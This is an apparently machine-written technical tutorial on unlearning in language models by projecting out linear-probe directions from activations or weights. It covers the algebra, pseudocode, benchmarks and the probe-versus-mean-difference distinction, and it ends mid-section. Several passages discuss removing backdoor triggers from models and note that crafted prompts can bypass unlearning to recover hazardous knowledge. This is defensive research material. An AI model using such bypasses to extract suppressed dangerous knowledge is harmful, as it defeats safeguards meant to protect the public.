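# Using a linear probe's weight vector to remove a direction from a language model for unlearning

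## What is a linear probe, and what would it mean to unlearn with one?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal states to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is toxic. The probe's learned weights define a direction in the space of those states. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Several research groups have combined the two by training a probe for some property and then changing the model so that its internal states no longer vary along the probe's direction.

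### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, describe the residual stream as the running sum that a transformer carries from layer to layer. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. If someone deletes something from the sum at one layer, a later layer may add it back.

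### Training a probe

The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used probes on image classifiers. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe takes a measurement without altering the network, because training it updates only the probe's own parameters.

For a language model the procedure starts with labelled prompts, some with the property of interest (label 1) and some without it (label 0). The researcher runs every prompt through the model and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, then computes a score

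s = wᵀh + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The problem is convex, so there are no false minima for the training to get stuck in. Researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights. They need it when the prompts are few, because with fewer examples than numbers in the activation many different weight vectors fit the labels equally well. Rupa and Andy ran into exactly this on the model GPT-2 Medium, where their examples did not pin down a single direction.

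A linear probe's error depends heavily on which layer it is fitted to. Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. A deeper layer cannot hold more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. A probe therefore measures how accessible the information is, and a probe that fails does not prove that the information is gone.

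The direction also changes from layer to layer in a language model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5. Each probe used the activation of the text's last token, which can carry information from all the tokens before it. Averaging over all tokens gave consistently weaker probes.

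### Why the weights are a direction

The activations with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary between the two predicted classes. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to define a "concept activation vector" as the vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier trained to separate examples of a concept from random examples.

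For example, a probe on a two-dimensional activation might have weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5. The length of w is 5, so the probe direction, w scaled to length one, is ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). Moving the activation one unit along ŵ raises the score by 5, and no other step of that length raises it more. Moving it along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to ŵ, does not change the score. The score therefore depends only on the activation's component along ŵ, and subtracting that component from each activation gives every input the same score, b.

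Whether a probe's direction corresponds to the concept depends on the prompts it was trained on, because logistic regression will use any difference between the two sets that helps separate them. Kim and colleagues note that even a random set of images produces a vector, so they repeated the training many times, typically 500, and kept only concepts that gave consistent results. Rupa and Andy wanted a direction for memorised text, but a probe trained on one memorised passage and one paraphrase scored 100% by picking up the words. They then tested probes on passages left out of the training and added a control in which the probe had to separate two sets of non-memorised paraphrases. In the middle layers, the control reached about 70% on GPT-2 Medium and about 80% on Mistral-7B, so only accuracy above those levels counts as evidence of a direction for memorisation.

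### What machine unlearning set out to do

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Many researchers take this to cover models trained on the data, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that lawyers still dispute this reading. A company can't find and delete one person's contribution to a model's weights the way it can delete a row from a database. It can train a new model on the remaining data, but this is expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to get the same result.

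Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the part of D whose influence should be removed) and R the retain set (the rest of D). Training involves chance, so a dataset determines a probability distribution over models. Exact unlearning turns a model trained on D into one drawn from the same distribution as models trained on R alone. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by at most a tolerance τ, under some measure of distance.

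That comparison is rarely practical for large language models, and most work now tries to suppress a body of knowledge or a kind of behaviour, defined by a policy instead of a list of documents. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where someone has to decide whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the original problem and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. By that standard, removing a probe direction is not unlearning, because the labels on a set of prompts define what should be removed. The wider usage has stuck anyway, and its goal is worth taking seriously in its own right. Bogen and colleagues argue that a model retrained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw a recognisable Spiderman, because models generalise. A developer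 who cares about the model's output therefore needs to do more than delete the data.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the two usual tests

Under the looser goal, the forget set becomes a sample of text representing the unwanted topic, and the retain set becomes a sample of ordinary text. Methods that train the model usually minimise a sum of two losses. One encourages the model to change from its original state on forget text, while the other discourages change on retain text.

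The standard test case is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The conference version counts 3,668 questions, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous facts, is close to them or forms a component of them. They leave out the most dangerous facts themselves because publishing those would be a hazard. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not show a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. Their forget set contains biology papers and text from the code-hosting site GitHub,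 and their retain set contains Wikipedia articles. They kept the test questions out of the training.

Researchers use Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) to check what a model retains after unlearning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5% on them, and the paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%. The test has about 14,000 questions with four options each, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025).

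Guessing scores 25% on both tests, so Atil and colleagues rescale accuracy as (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75, which sets guessing to 0 and turns Zephyr-7B's MMLU score of 58.5% into 0.45. Both tests are needed to judge unlearning, because a model that nobody has edited also keeps its general knowledge. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B with a method they call CUT, its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores on the MMLU subjects nearest the target, virology and computer security, dropped steeply despite the small change in the average.

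### Three things "unlearned" can mean

A claim that a model has unlearned something can refer to its activations, to its outputs or to its future.

The claim about activations is that the information can no longer be read from them. Researchers can check this with a refit test, which means training a new probe on the edited model. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran this test on image classifiers after applying several methods for unlearning a class of images. One method, tested on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, fine-tuned the network on random labels for the unwanted class. The network's own accuracy on that class fell to 0%, yet a new linear probe on its last-layer activations identified the class 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% before unlearning. A probe on a network trained from scratch without the class still identified it 77.4% of the time,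 so features learned from the other nine classes are evidently enough to recognize the tenth in most cases. Above-chance probe accuracy therefore does not prove that a trace of the forgotten data remains, and the fairest baseline, when retraining is feasible, is the probe's accuracy on the retrained model.

The claim about outputs is that the model no longer produces the information. WMDP accuracy and most other benchmarks in the field test this. Such tests are easy to run and address the harm directly, but a model that refuses every question on a topic can pass them while still having the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues list studies in which paraphrasing or translating the question recovered the supposedly forgotten answer.

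The claim about the future is that nobody can easily restore the removed knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use a strict version of this claim. If unlearning has removed a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the weights should contain no information about which answer is true. To test this, they unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and measured its accuracy on 157 others. Retraining on some facts cannot teach the rest, so any recovery must come from information still in the weights. For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning with every method they tried.

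Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. Gao and colleagues' classifiers no longer produced the output, but their activations were still readable. The opposite case, where probes fail but the model retains the knowledge, is harder to notice. Li and colleagues found that linear probes on their unlearned models did barely better than guessing at WMDP questions, and concluded that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. The conference version of their work presents a related method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes activations on forget text towards a random vector. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail on RMU models too, but that hand-written prompts designed to bypass the unlearning still extract the answers. Activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so a probe can find nothing in the activations from one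 set of prompts while the fact is still stored in the weights.

### Where the idea came from

Deleting a direction is an older practice than large language models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that gender corresponded to a direction in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems used for words, and subtracted it from words such as "nurse" that should be neutral. A year later, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which take the direction from a trained classifier, but they used them only to measure a concept's influence on a network's decisions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a classifier to find a property and then deleted the classifier's direction. A fresh classifier could often still find the property, so they repeated both steps, 35 times in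 their experiment on gender. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the term representation engineering for the broader programme of reading and controlling language models through directions, which they usually obtained by comparing activations on contrasting prompts instead of fitting a classifier. CUT, from 2024, adapted that approach for unlearning. The studies of 2026 returned to probe weights. Atil and colleagues train models to lose a toxicity direction at several layers at once, and Rupa and Andy do the same for memorised passages. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, take probe directions for concepts such as truthfulness and either push activations on hazardous text along them or remove that component, so the direction they edit is different from the knowledge they want to remove.

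## How is a probe direction removed from activations or weights?

A developer can use a small piece of code to remove a probe direction from a model's activations each time the model runs, or make a single permanent change to the weight matrices that produce those activations. The algebra is nearly the same for both and can be shown in two dimensions.

Take again the probe with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5, so that ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that a prompt with the concept produces the activation p = (2, 1) and a prompt without it produces n = (−1, 1). The probe scores them 5 and −4, and their components along ŵ are 2 and 0.2. Four edits give these results:

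| Edit | Formula | p becomes | n becomes | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, c = 2 | h − cŵ | (0.8, −0.6) | (−2.2, −0.6) | −5 and −14 |
| Projecting out | h − (ŵᵀh)ŵ | (0.8, −0.6) | (−1.12, 0.84) | −5 and −5 |
| Partial removal, c = 0.5 | h − c(ŵᵀh)ŵ | (1.4, 0.2) | (−1.06, 0.92) | 0 and −4.5 |
| Mean-preserving removal | h − (ŵᵀh − m)ŵ | (1.46, 0.28) | (−0.46, 1.72) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

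### Steering

Steering subtracts the same vector from every activation. *SWEET* (2026), which concerns misleading cues in language-model reasoning, writes it as h + αv, where α controls the sign and size of the change. With v = ŵ and α = −c, the probe's score changes from s to s − c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Here ‖w‖ is 5 and c is 2, so both scores fall by 10 and the gap between them stays at 9.

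Steering along ŵ is the most efficient way to change this probe's prediction, because no other step of the same length changes the score more, as a blog post by the research group EleutherAI also proves. A new probe can still recover the same information by keeping the same weights and raising its bias by 10 to offset the shift. Steering may still change the model's output, because later layers receive different vectors.

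### Projecting out

Projecting out subtracts each activation's own component along ŵ, so the amount subtracted varies between activations. Since ŵ has length one, the remaining component is ŵᵀh − (ŵᵀh)(ŵᵀŵ) = 0. Every input then gets the score b, here −5, so the probe gives every prompt a 0.7% probability of containing the concept. This probability depends only on the bias, and with b = 5 it would be 99.3% for every prompt.

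Removing the component along ŵ is the smallest change to h that brings the score to b. Any vector d added to h to reach that score must satisfy ŵᵀd = −ŵᵀh. A vector is at least as long as its component along any direction, so d has length at least |ŵᵀh|, with equality only if d lies along ŵ. For p = (2, 1), this minimum is 2. Changing only the second coordinate, to give (2, −1.5), also brings the score to −5 but moves the activation by 2.5.

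In matrix form the operation is h → (I − ŵŵᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It does not change the part of h perpendicular to ŵ, so p and n are still 2.4 apart after the edit, compared with 3 before.

### Partial and mean-preserving removal

A coefficient c controls how much of the direction is removed. Dang and colleagues use h − c(ŵᵀh)ŵ as the target activations when they train a model on forget text. Full projection is the case c = 1. Setting c = 0.5 halves the gap between the two classes' scores, but a new probe can undo this by doubling its weight along ŵ. Any c above 1 reverses the order of the two classes.

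Full projection sets the component along ŵ to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. Setting it instead to m, the average component along ŵ on ordinary text, keeps activations closer to what later layers normally receive. In the example, m is (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1, so each activation moves by 0.9 and both get a score of 0.5, the average of the original scores. The average m is also the constant that minimises the mean squared size of the edit.

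Setting the component along ŵ to zero and setting it to its average, m, give results that differ only by the fixed vector mŵ, so both remove the same information. Setting it to zero is the same as setting it to its average and then steering by −mŵ. If the zero version damages the model more, the extra damage comes from this steering.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, protect the average in another way. Before looking for directions that separate toxic from non-toxic sentences in GPT-2, they subtract from the data any component along the mean non-toxic activation. That mean corresponds to commas and words such as "and" and "the", which the model needs all the time. Every direction they then remove is at right angles to the mean, so the average component along it is zero, and setting the component to zero sets it to its average. A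 developer could adjust a probe direction in the same way, but the removed direction would no longer be exactly ŵ, so the original probe would keep some of its signal.

### Editing the weights instead

Code that edits activations has to run with the model, and anyone who holds the weights can delete it. Weight orthogonalisation makes the change part of the model. Each transformer layer usually adds to the residual stream twice, first from attention, which moves information between tokens, and then from a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which processes each token separately. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write this as

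h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

where ℓ is the layer, each z is a vector of intermediate values and each W is an output matrix. The stream begins with the token embeddings, as *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out, so the embedding matrix writes to it too.

The edit replaces each of these matrices by

W′ = (I − ŵŵᵀ)W = W − ŵ(ŵᵀW).

Each column of a feed-forward output matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. The formula projects ŵ out of every column. If W has the columns p and n, W′ has the columns (0.8, −0.6) and (−1.12, 0.84). For z = (1, 1), W outputs (1, 2), whose component along ŵ is 2.2, and W′ outputs (−0.32, 0.24), whose component along ŵ is 0, as it is for every z. Any bias vector the layer adds and each token's embedding need the same projection.

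Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, give a reason to prefer this formula to other edits. They treat a feed-forward matrix as a map from inputs to desired outputs and find the least-squares fit among matrices whose outputs have no component in a forbidden subspace. This is the unconstrained least-squares fit multiplied by I − P, where P projects onto the forbidden subspace. The result supports editing a trained model only if its matrix is already close to the unconstrained fit, which they assume.

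Their experiment also shows that the best edit for a subspace can still remove too much. They projected 256 directions associated with gender stereotypes out of nine feed-forward matrices in LLaMA 7B. The influence of stereotypes on the model's choice between "he" and "she" fell from 0.235 to about zero on their scale, but the influence of words' actual gender also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. The formula can guarantee that a matrix no longer writes along the chosen directions, but it can't guarantee that those directions contain only the unwanted concept.

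### When the two edits are the same

Editing the weights and projecting the activations can produce identical activations, apart from rounding. This requires orthogonalising every matrix, bias and embedding that writes to the residual stream against ŵ in one model, and projecting the same ŵ out after the embeddings and after every write in the other. With edited weights, the stream starts with no component along ŵ, and no layer adds one. With projection, the stream starts from the same projected embedding, so the first attention part receives the same input. Projecting its write gives the same sum as writing with edited weights, and the argument repeats for each later write. Projecting only at the end of each layer isn't equivalent, because the feed-forward part would read the attention part's write before the projection.

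The equivalence also assumes full removal. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) uses the weight edit at partial strength, which reduces each write once. A partial projection after every layer would reduce the same write repeatedly. With c = 0.5, ten layers would shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size along the removed direction.

Editing one layer's weight matrices stops that layer from writing along ŵ, but doesn't remove what the embeddings and earlier layers have already written there. Projecting ŵ out of the activations at that layer removes everything written along it so far, although later layers can write along ŵ again. Rupa and Andy saw this in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, when they projected out a probe direction for memorised text after layer four. The probes' advantage over the paraphrase control fell from 64 to 16 percentage points at that layer and partly recovered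 by layer six.

Many weight edits are deliberately partial. Uppaal and colleagues change only feed-forward matrices, from a chosen layer upwards. Kim, Lampos and Drayson, who remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), edit layers 12 to 34 of Gemma-3-4B. In one test, the trigger still worked 3% of the time after this edit, and the model's benchmark performance fell by 0.21%. Editing all 34 layers stopped the trigger completely, but performance fell by 4.05%. Making a weight edit fully equivalent to projecting out the direction can therefore substantially reduce the model's performance.

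Probe directions usually change from layer to layer, as they did in Atil and colleagues' study, so orthogonalising each layer's matrices against only that layer's direction can leave part of a later layer's direction in the activations. Suppose layer 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and layer 2 has (1, 0). After the edit, layer 1 might write (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along its own direction but a component of 0.8 along layer 2's. Orthogonalising layer 2's matrices doesn't remove that component, but projecting layer 2's direction out of the activations at layer 2 would. A developer can also orthogonalise every matrix against all the directions together, but this removes a larger subspace.

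Transformers rescale activations to control their size. Many models rescale only the input to each attention or MLP block, so the block's output matrix writes directly to the residual stream. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) describes a design that also normalises the block's output before adding it to the stream, and names Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

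The normalisation's division only changes the vector's length, but its gains can reintroduce a component along ŵ. Suppose ŵ is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited matrix writes (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to it. Dividing by the root mean square, 0.71, gives (1.13, −0.85), and gains of 1 and 2 turn this into (1.13, −1.70), whose component along ŵ is −0.68. To prevent this, one can multiply ŵ by the gains, coordinate by coordinate, scale the result to length one and orthogonalise the matrix against that vector instead. The write then has no component along ŵ after the gains. Its other components still differ slightly from those produced by projecting after the normalisation, because the edit changes the divisor.

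Kim, Lampos and Drayson note that Gemma 3 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, while Qwen3 doesn't. Their removal formula doesn't account for this difference, yet it cut the average success rate of six backdoor attacks on Gemma from 99.5% to 1.7%, so an inexact edit can still change behaviour. The two smallest Gemma 4 models also have a separate set of embeddings for each layer, which is another place to edit.

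### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the number of directions

The layer where a probe is most accurate may be a poor place to remove the concept it detects. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a 24-layer recurrent model, to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but projecting out its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 46.3 points at the twentieth layer. Pythia-160M, a transformer, showed the same pattern, with the best probe at the last of 12 layers and the largest loss of model accuracy at the eighth. When several layers tie for best probe, a small random difference between training runs determines which one a developer edits. Jiang takes the earliest layer with probe accuracy within half a point of the maximum.

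The probe must be trained on the same activations that the edit changes. Some software returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, while an edit to that layer acts before it. A probe trained on the normalised activations therefore gives the wrong direction to remove, and the code will not warn of the mismatch.

The choice of token positions also affects how well removal works. Kim, Lampos and Drayson compared ways of estimating a backdoor direction, using differences of means instead of probes. When they averaged over all the response tokens, the attack still worked after orthogonalisation 5.5% of the time on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. When they used only the last token of the prompt, it worked 100% of the time on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. A direction estimated from one token may be good enough for reading a concept but poor for removing it.

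Removing one direction is often not enough. To remove k directions, one makes them perpendicular to one another and of length one, puts them in the columns of a matrix Q, and replaces h by h − Q(Qᵀh). If the directions are not perpendicular, removing one can bring back part of another. For example, removing (0.6, 0.8) from p and then (1, 0) leaves (0, −0.6), which again has a component along (0.6, 0.8). Further directions can come from a probe for several classes, or from training a new probe after each removal, as in iterative nullspace projection. Rupa and Andy needed four rounds to bring a new probe's accuracy below 55%.

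The penalty on large weights changes the direction of w as well as its length. Jiang chose the penalty's strength by testing on the hardest case, which had 64,000 training examples. One very strong penalty cut a probe's accuracy at one layer from 97.8% to 41.8%, and a direction from such a probe would be a poor guide to what the activations contain.

### Probes trained on standardised features

Before fitting a probe, researchers often standardise each coordinate of the activations by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ, which helps training converge. The resulting weights, w_z, apply to the standardised activations, so using them directly on raw activations removes the wrong direction. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's σ gives the weights for raw activations, w = w_z/σ.

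Dividing by the standard deviations inflates the weights of coordinates that barely vary. Suppose w_z = (1, 1) and two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. The probe relies on both equally, but in raw space w is (0.5, 10) and ŵ is about (0.05, 1.00), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. Projecting out ŵ makes the probe's score constant but removes only 0.5% of the activations' variance. The first coordinate, which supplied half of the probe's signal, barely changes.

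Jiang therefore compares the variance along ŵ with the variance along random directions at the same layer. Most of the probe directions had tens of times more variance than the random ones. For a pretrained Mamba model that tracked whether a string held an odd or even number of ones, the average ratio was 1.0, and removing the direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Such a small loss is weak evidence about whether the model uses the information, because the edit barely changed the activations. Jiang disregards single-direction results whenever the ratio is below three. Random directions are a fair comparison because they are almost perpendicular to ŵ. Dang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, when activations have 4,096 dimensions, at least 98.8% of random directions have an absolute cosine similarity with ŵ of at most 0.05.

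Another solution is to project in the standardised space and convert the result back, which subtracts a multiple of σ × w_z instead of a multiple of ŵ. This also gives the original probe a constant score, and no smaller change does so when distance is measured in standard deviations. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, uses a related projection that also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

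### The procedure in pseudocode

The procedure below performs full removal with either edit. It computes Q(Qᵀh) in two steps to avoid building a large matrix, which would have 26 million entries for the 5,120-number activations that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) edits this way. That paper also counts how often the editing code runs, because general capability would also stay intact if the code never ran.

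```
INPUT: model, labelled prompts (X, y), ordinary text R,
       layer L, token position t, number of directions k

# 1. Collect activations, one row per prompt
H = activations(model, X, layer=L, position=t)
split H and y into train and test, keeping related prompts together

# 2. Find k perpendicular directions
Q = empty matrix with d rows
repeat k times:
    E     = H_train - (H_train Q) Qᵀ
    mu, s = mean and standard deviation of each column of E
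    s     = max(s, small constant)
    w_z   = logistic_regression((E - mu) / s, y_train, penalty=L2)
    w     = w_z / s                      # back to raw space
    w     = w - Q (Qᵀ w)                 # perpendicular to earlier ones
    add w / length(w) to Q as a new column

# 3. Check that the first direction carries real variance
q     = first column of Q
ratio = variance(H q) / average variance(H u) over random unit vectors u
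if ratio < 3: warn that a null result will mean little

# 4. Choose the value to leave behind
m = 0, or the average of Qᵀh over R at layer L

# 5a. EITHER edit activations at layer L, for every token, on every run
h = h - Q (Qᵀh - m)
calls = calls + 1

# 5b. OR edit weights, once
for each matrix W (and bias b) that writes to the residual stream:
    G = Q
    if a normalisation with gains g follows the write:
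        G = perpendicular unit columns spanning (g × each column of Q)
    W = W - G (GᵀW)
    b = b - G (Gᵀb)
for each token embedding e:
    e = e - Q (Qᵀe - m)

# 6. Test the edited model
if 5a: confirm calls > 0
confirm that the first probe gives every test prompt the same score
train a new probe on the edited activations and record its accuracy
measure behaviour on the forget set and the retain set
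```

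## How does a probe's weight vector differ from a representation-engineering direction?

A developer can steer along or project out any direction, whether or not it comes from a probe. Representation engineering usually derives directions from averages or principal components of activations, and these directions can differ greatly from the probe's ŵ even when both come from the same prompts. The choice matters for unlearning because a direction that predicts a concept well may have little to do with how later layers use that concept.

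### How representation engineering finds a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average activation on prompts with the concept and μ₀ the average on prompts without it, then

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

When the prompts come in contrasting pairs, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector. Computing δ requires no training, but δ is also the value of v in the least-squares fit h ≈ c + yv, where h is the activation, y is the label (0 or 1), and c and v are vectors that are the same for every prompt. The difference of means therefore predicts the activation from the label, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

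The other common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Zou and colleagues introduced, linear artificial tomography (LAT). LAT pairs activations at random, subtracts one from the other, scales each difference to length one and takes the first principal component of the scaled differences. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so it finds the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation.

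Suppose half the prompts have the concept and the activations within each class have covariance Σ. Without the scaling step, the random differences have covariance 2Σ + ½δδᵀ. The second term comes from the concept, and the first from everything else that varies between prompts. The first principal component lies close to δ only if ‖δ‖²/4 is large compared with the variances in Σ.

Researchers can achieve this by making the prompts uniform. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote true and false statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that little besides truth varied within a dataset. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the true and false statements separated visibly along the first two principal components. Matched pairs help similarly, because whatever the two prompts share cancels when their activations are subtracted.

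### Why the probe tilts away from the mean difference

Suppose that activations with the concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁, that those without it follow one with mean μ₀, and that both have covariance Σ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an activation h has the concept are

−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) + k

where k depends only on how common the two classes are. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because the classes share Σ. The rest is linear:

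(Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀh + b.

Logistic regression models the log-odds as wᵀh + b, so with enough data and no penalty on large weights, it converges to w = Σ⁻¹δ. Linear discriminant analysis computes the same direction directly from the means and the covariance.

Along the principal axes of Σ, the formula becomes wᵢ = δᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance within each class along axis i. Relative to δ, the probe therefore gives more weight to axes with less noise. Its weight vector points in the same direction as δ only if Σδ is a multiple of δ, as it is when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

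*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-dimensional example. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so δ = (3, 0). The noise has variance 1.02 in the first coordinate and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The formula gives w ∝ (1, 2), which is 63° away from δ. The second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, although its average is the same in both classes.

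The large weight on the second coordinate cancels noise. When noise pushes the first coordinate up, it tends to push the second down, so h₁ + 2h₂ has a noise variance of only 0.42, while the gap between the classes is still 3. The correlation with the label rises from 0.83 for the first coordinate alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum. If the classes are equally common, the error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%.

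PCA on the same numbers gives a third direction. The first component of the whole dataset is about 5° from δ, because the concept accounts for most of the variance. If the class means were only 0.5 apart, the component would be 16° from δ and within a degree of the noise's main axis, while the directions of δ and w would not change.

Limited training data tilts a probe's weight vector further. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studies linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. With n training examples, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along that direction and of the target. Ordinary least squares divides this covariance by σ_v², so the direction gets a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as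 the direction's variance shrinks. The weight vector can therefore point mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared weights, limits the problem. Along each principal axis of the activations the weight becomes

w_v = cov_v/(σ_v² + λ/n)

where cov_v is the covariance between the activations along that axis and the target. As λ grows, the denominators become nearly equal and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a yes-or-no label those covariances are a multiple of δ. A heavily penalised logistic probe has the same limit, since the slope of its loss at w = 0 is proportional to −δ. The probe's weights and the mean difference are therefore two ends of a range, and the penalty decides where a given probe falls between them. Two papers that both remove "the probe direction" may be removing quite different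 vectors if their penalties differ.

### Filters and patterns

Brain-imaging researchers met the same problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors. A sensor can have a large weight without picking up the mental process being studied. Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, which is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. In these terms, a probe's w is a filter and δ is a pattern.

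Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal never reaches the second sensor. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut might remove healthy tissue unrelated to the function in question. Projecting out a probe direction carries the same risk, because ŵ includes components that only cancel noise.

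Haufe and colleagues prove that a set of filters determines a unique set of patterns, provided that the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signals. If the columns of W are the filters, the columns of

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

are the patterns, where Σ_x is the covariance of all the data and Σ_ŝ the covariance of the extracted signals. For a single probe this reduces to a ∝ Σ_x w. In the two-dimensional example, Σ_x has variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, since the gap between the classes adds 2.25 to the first variance. Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which points along δ.

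For any two classes with a shared covariance Σ, multiplying the probe's weight vector w = Σ⁻¹δ by the overall activation covariance Σ_x gives a pattern proportional to δ, the difference between the class means. If the classes are equally common, Σ_x = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, so Σ_x w = (1 + ¼δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ. Anyone who wants the pattern can therefore skip the probe and subtract the two means. The conversion is still useful when only the probe's weights and some unlabelled activations are available. Multiplying a pattern by Σ_x⁻¹ turns it back into a filter.

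A pattern shows how the data vary with the label, and that variation may include features other than the concept itself. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted. They suggest that another feature, such as a close association between two words, correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. A mean difference or a probe from either dataset alone would include that feature, but combining the datasets should cancel it out.

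### Tests on image networks

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, the classifier directions that Kim and colleagues introduced. The paper compares classifier weights with a pattern-based vector, which equals δ for a yes-or-no concept.

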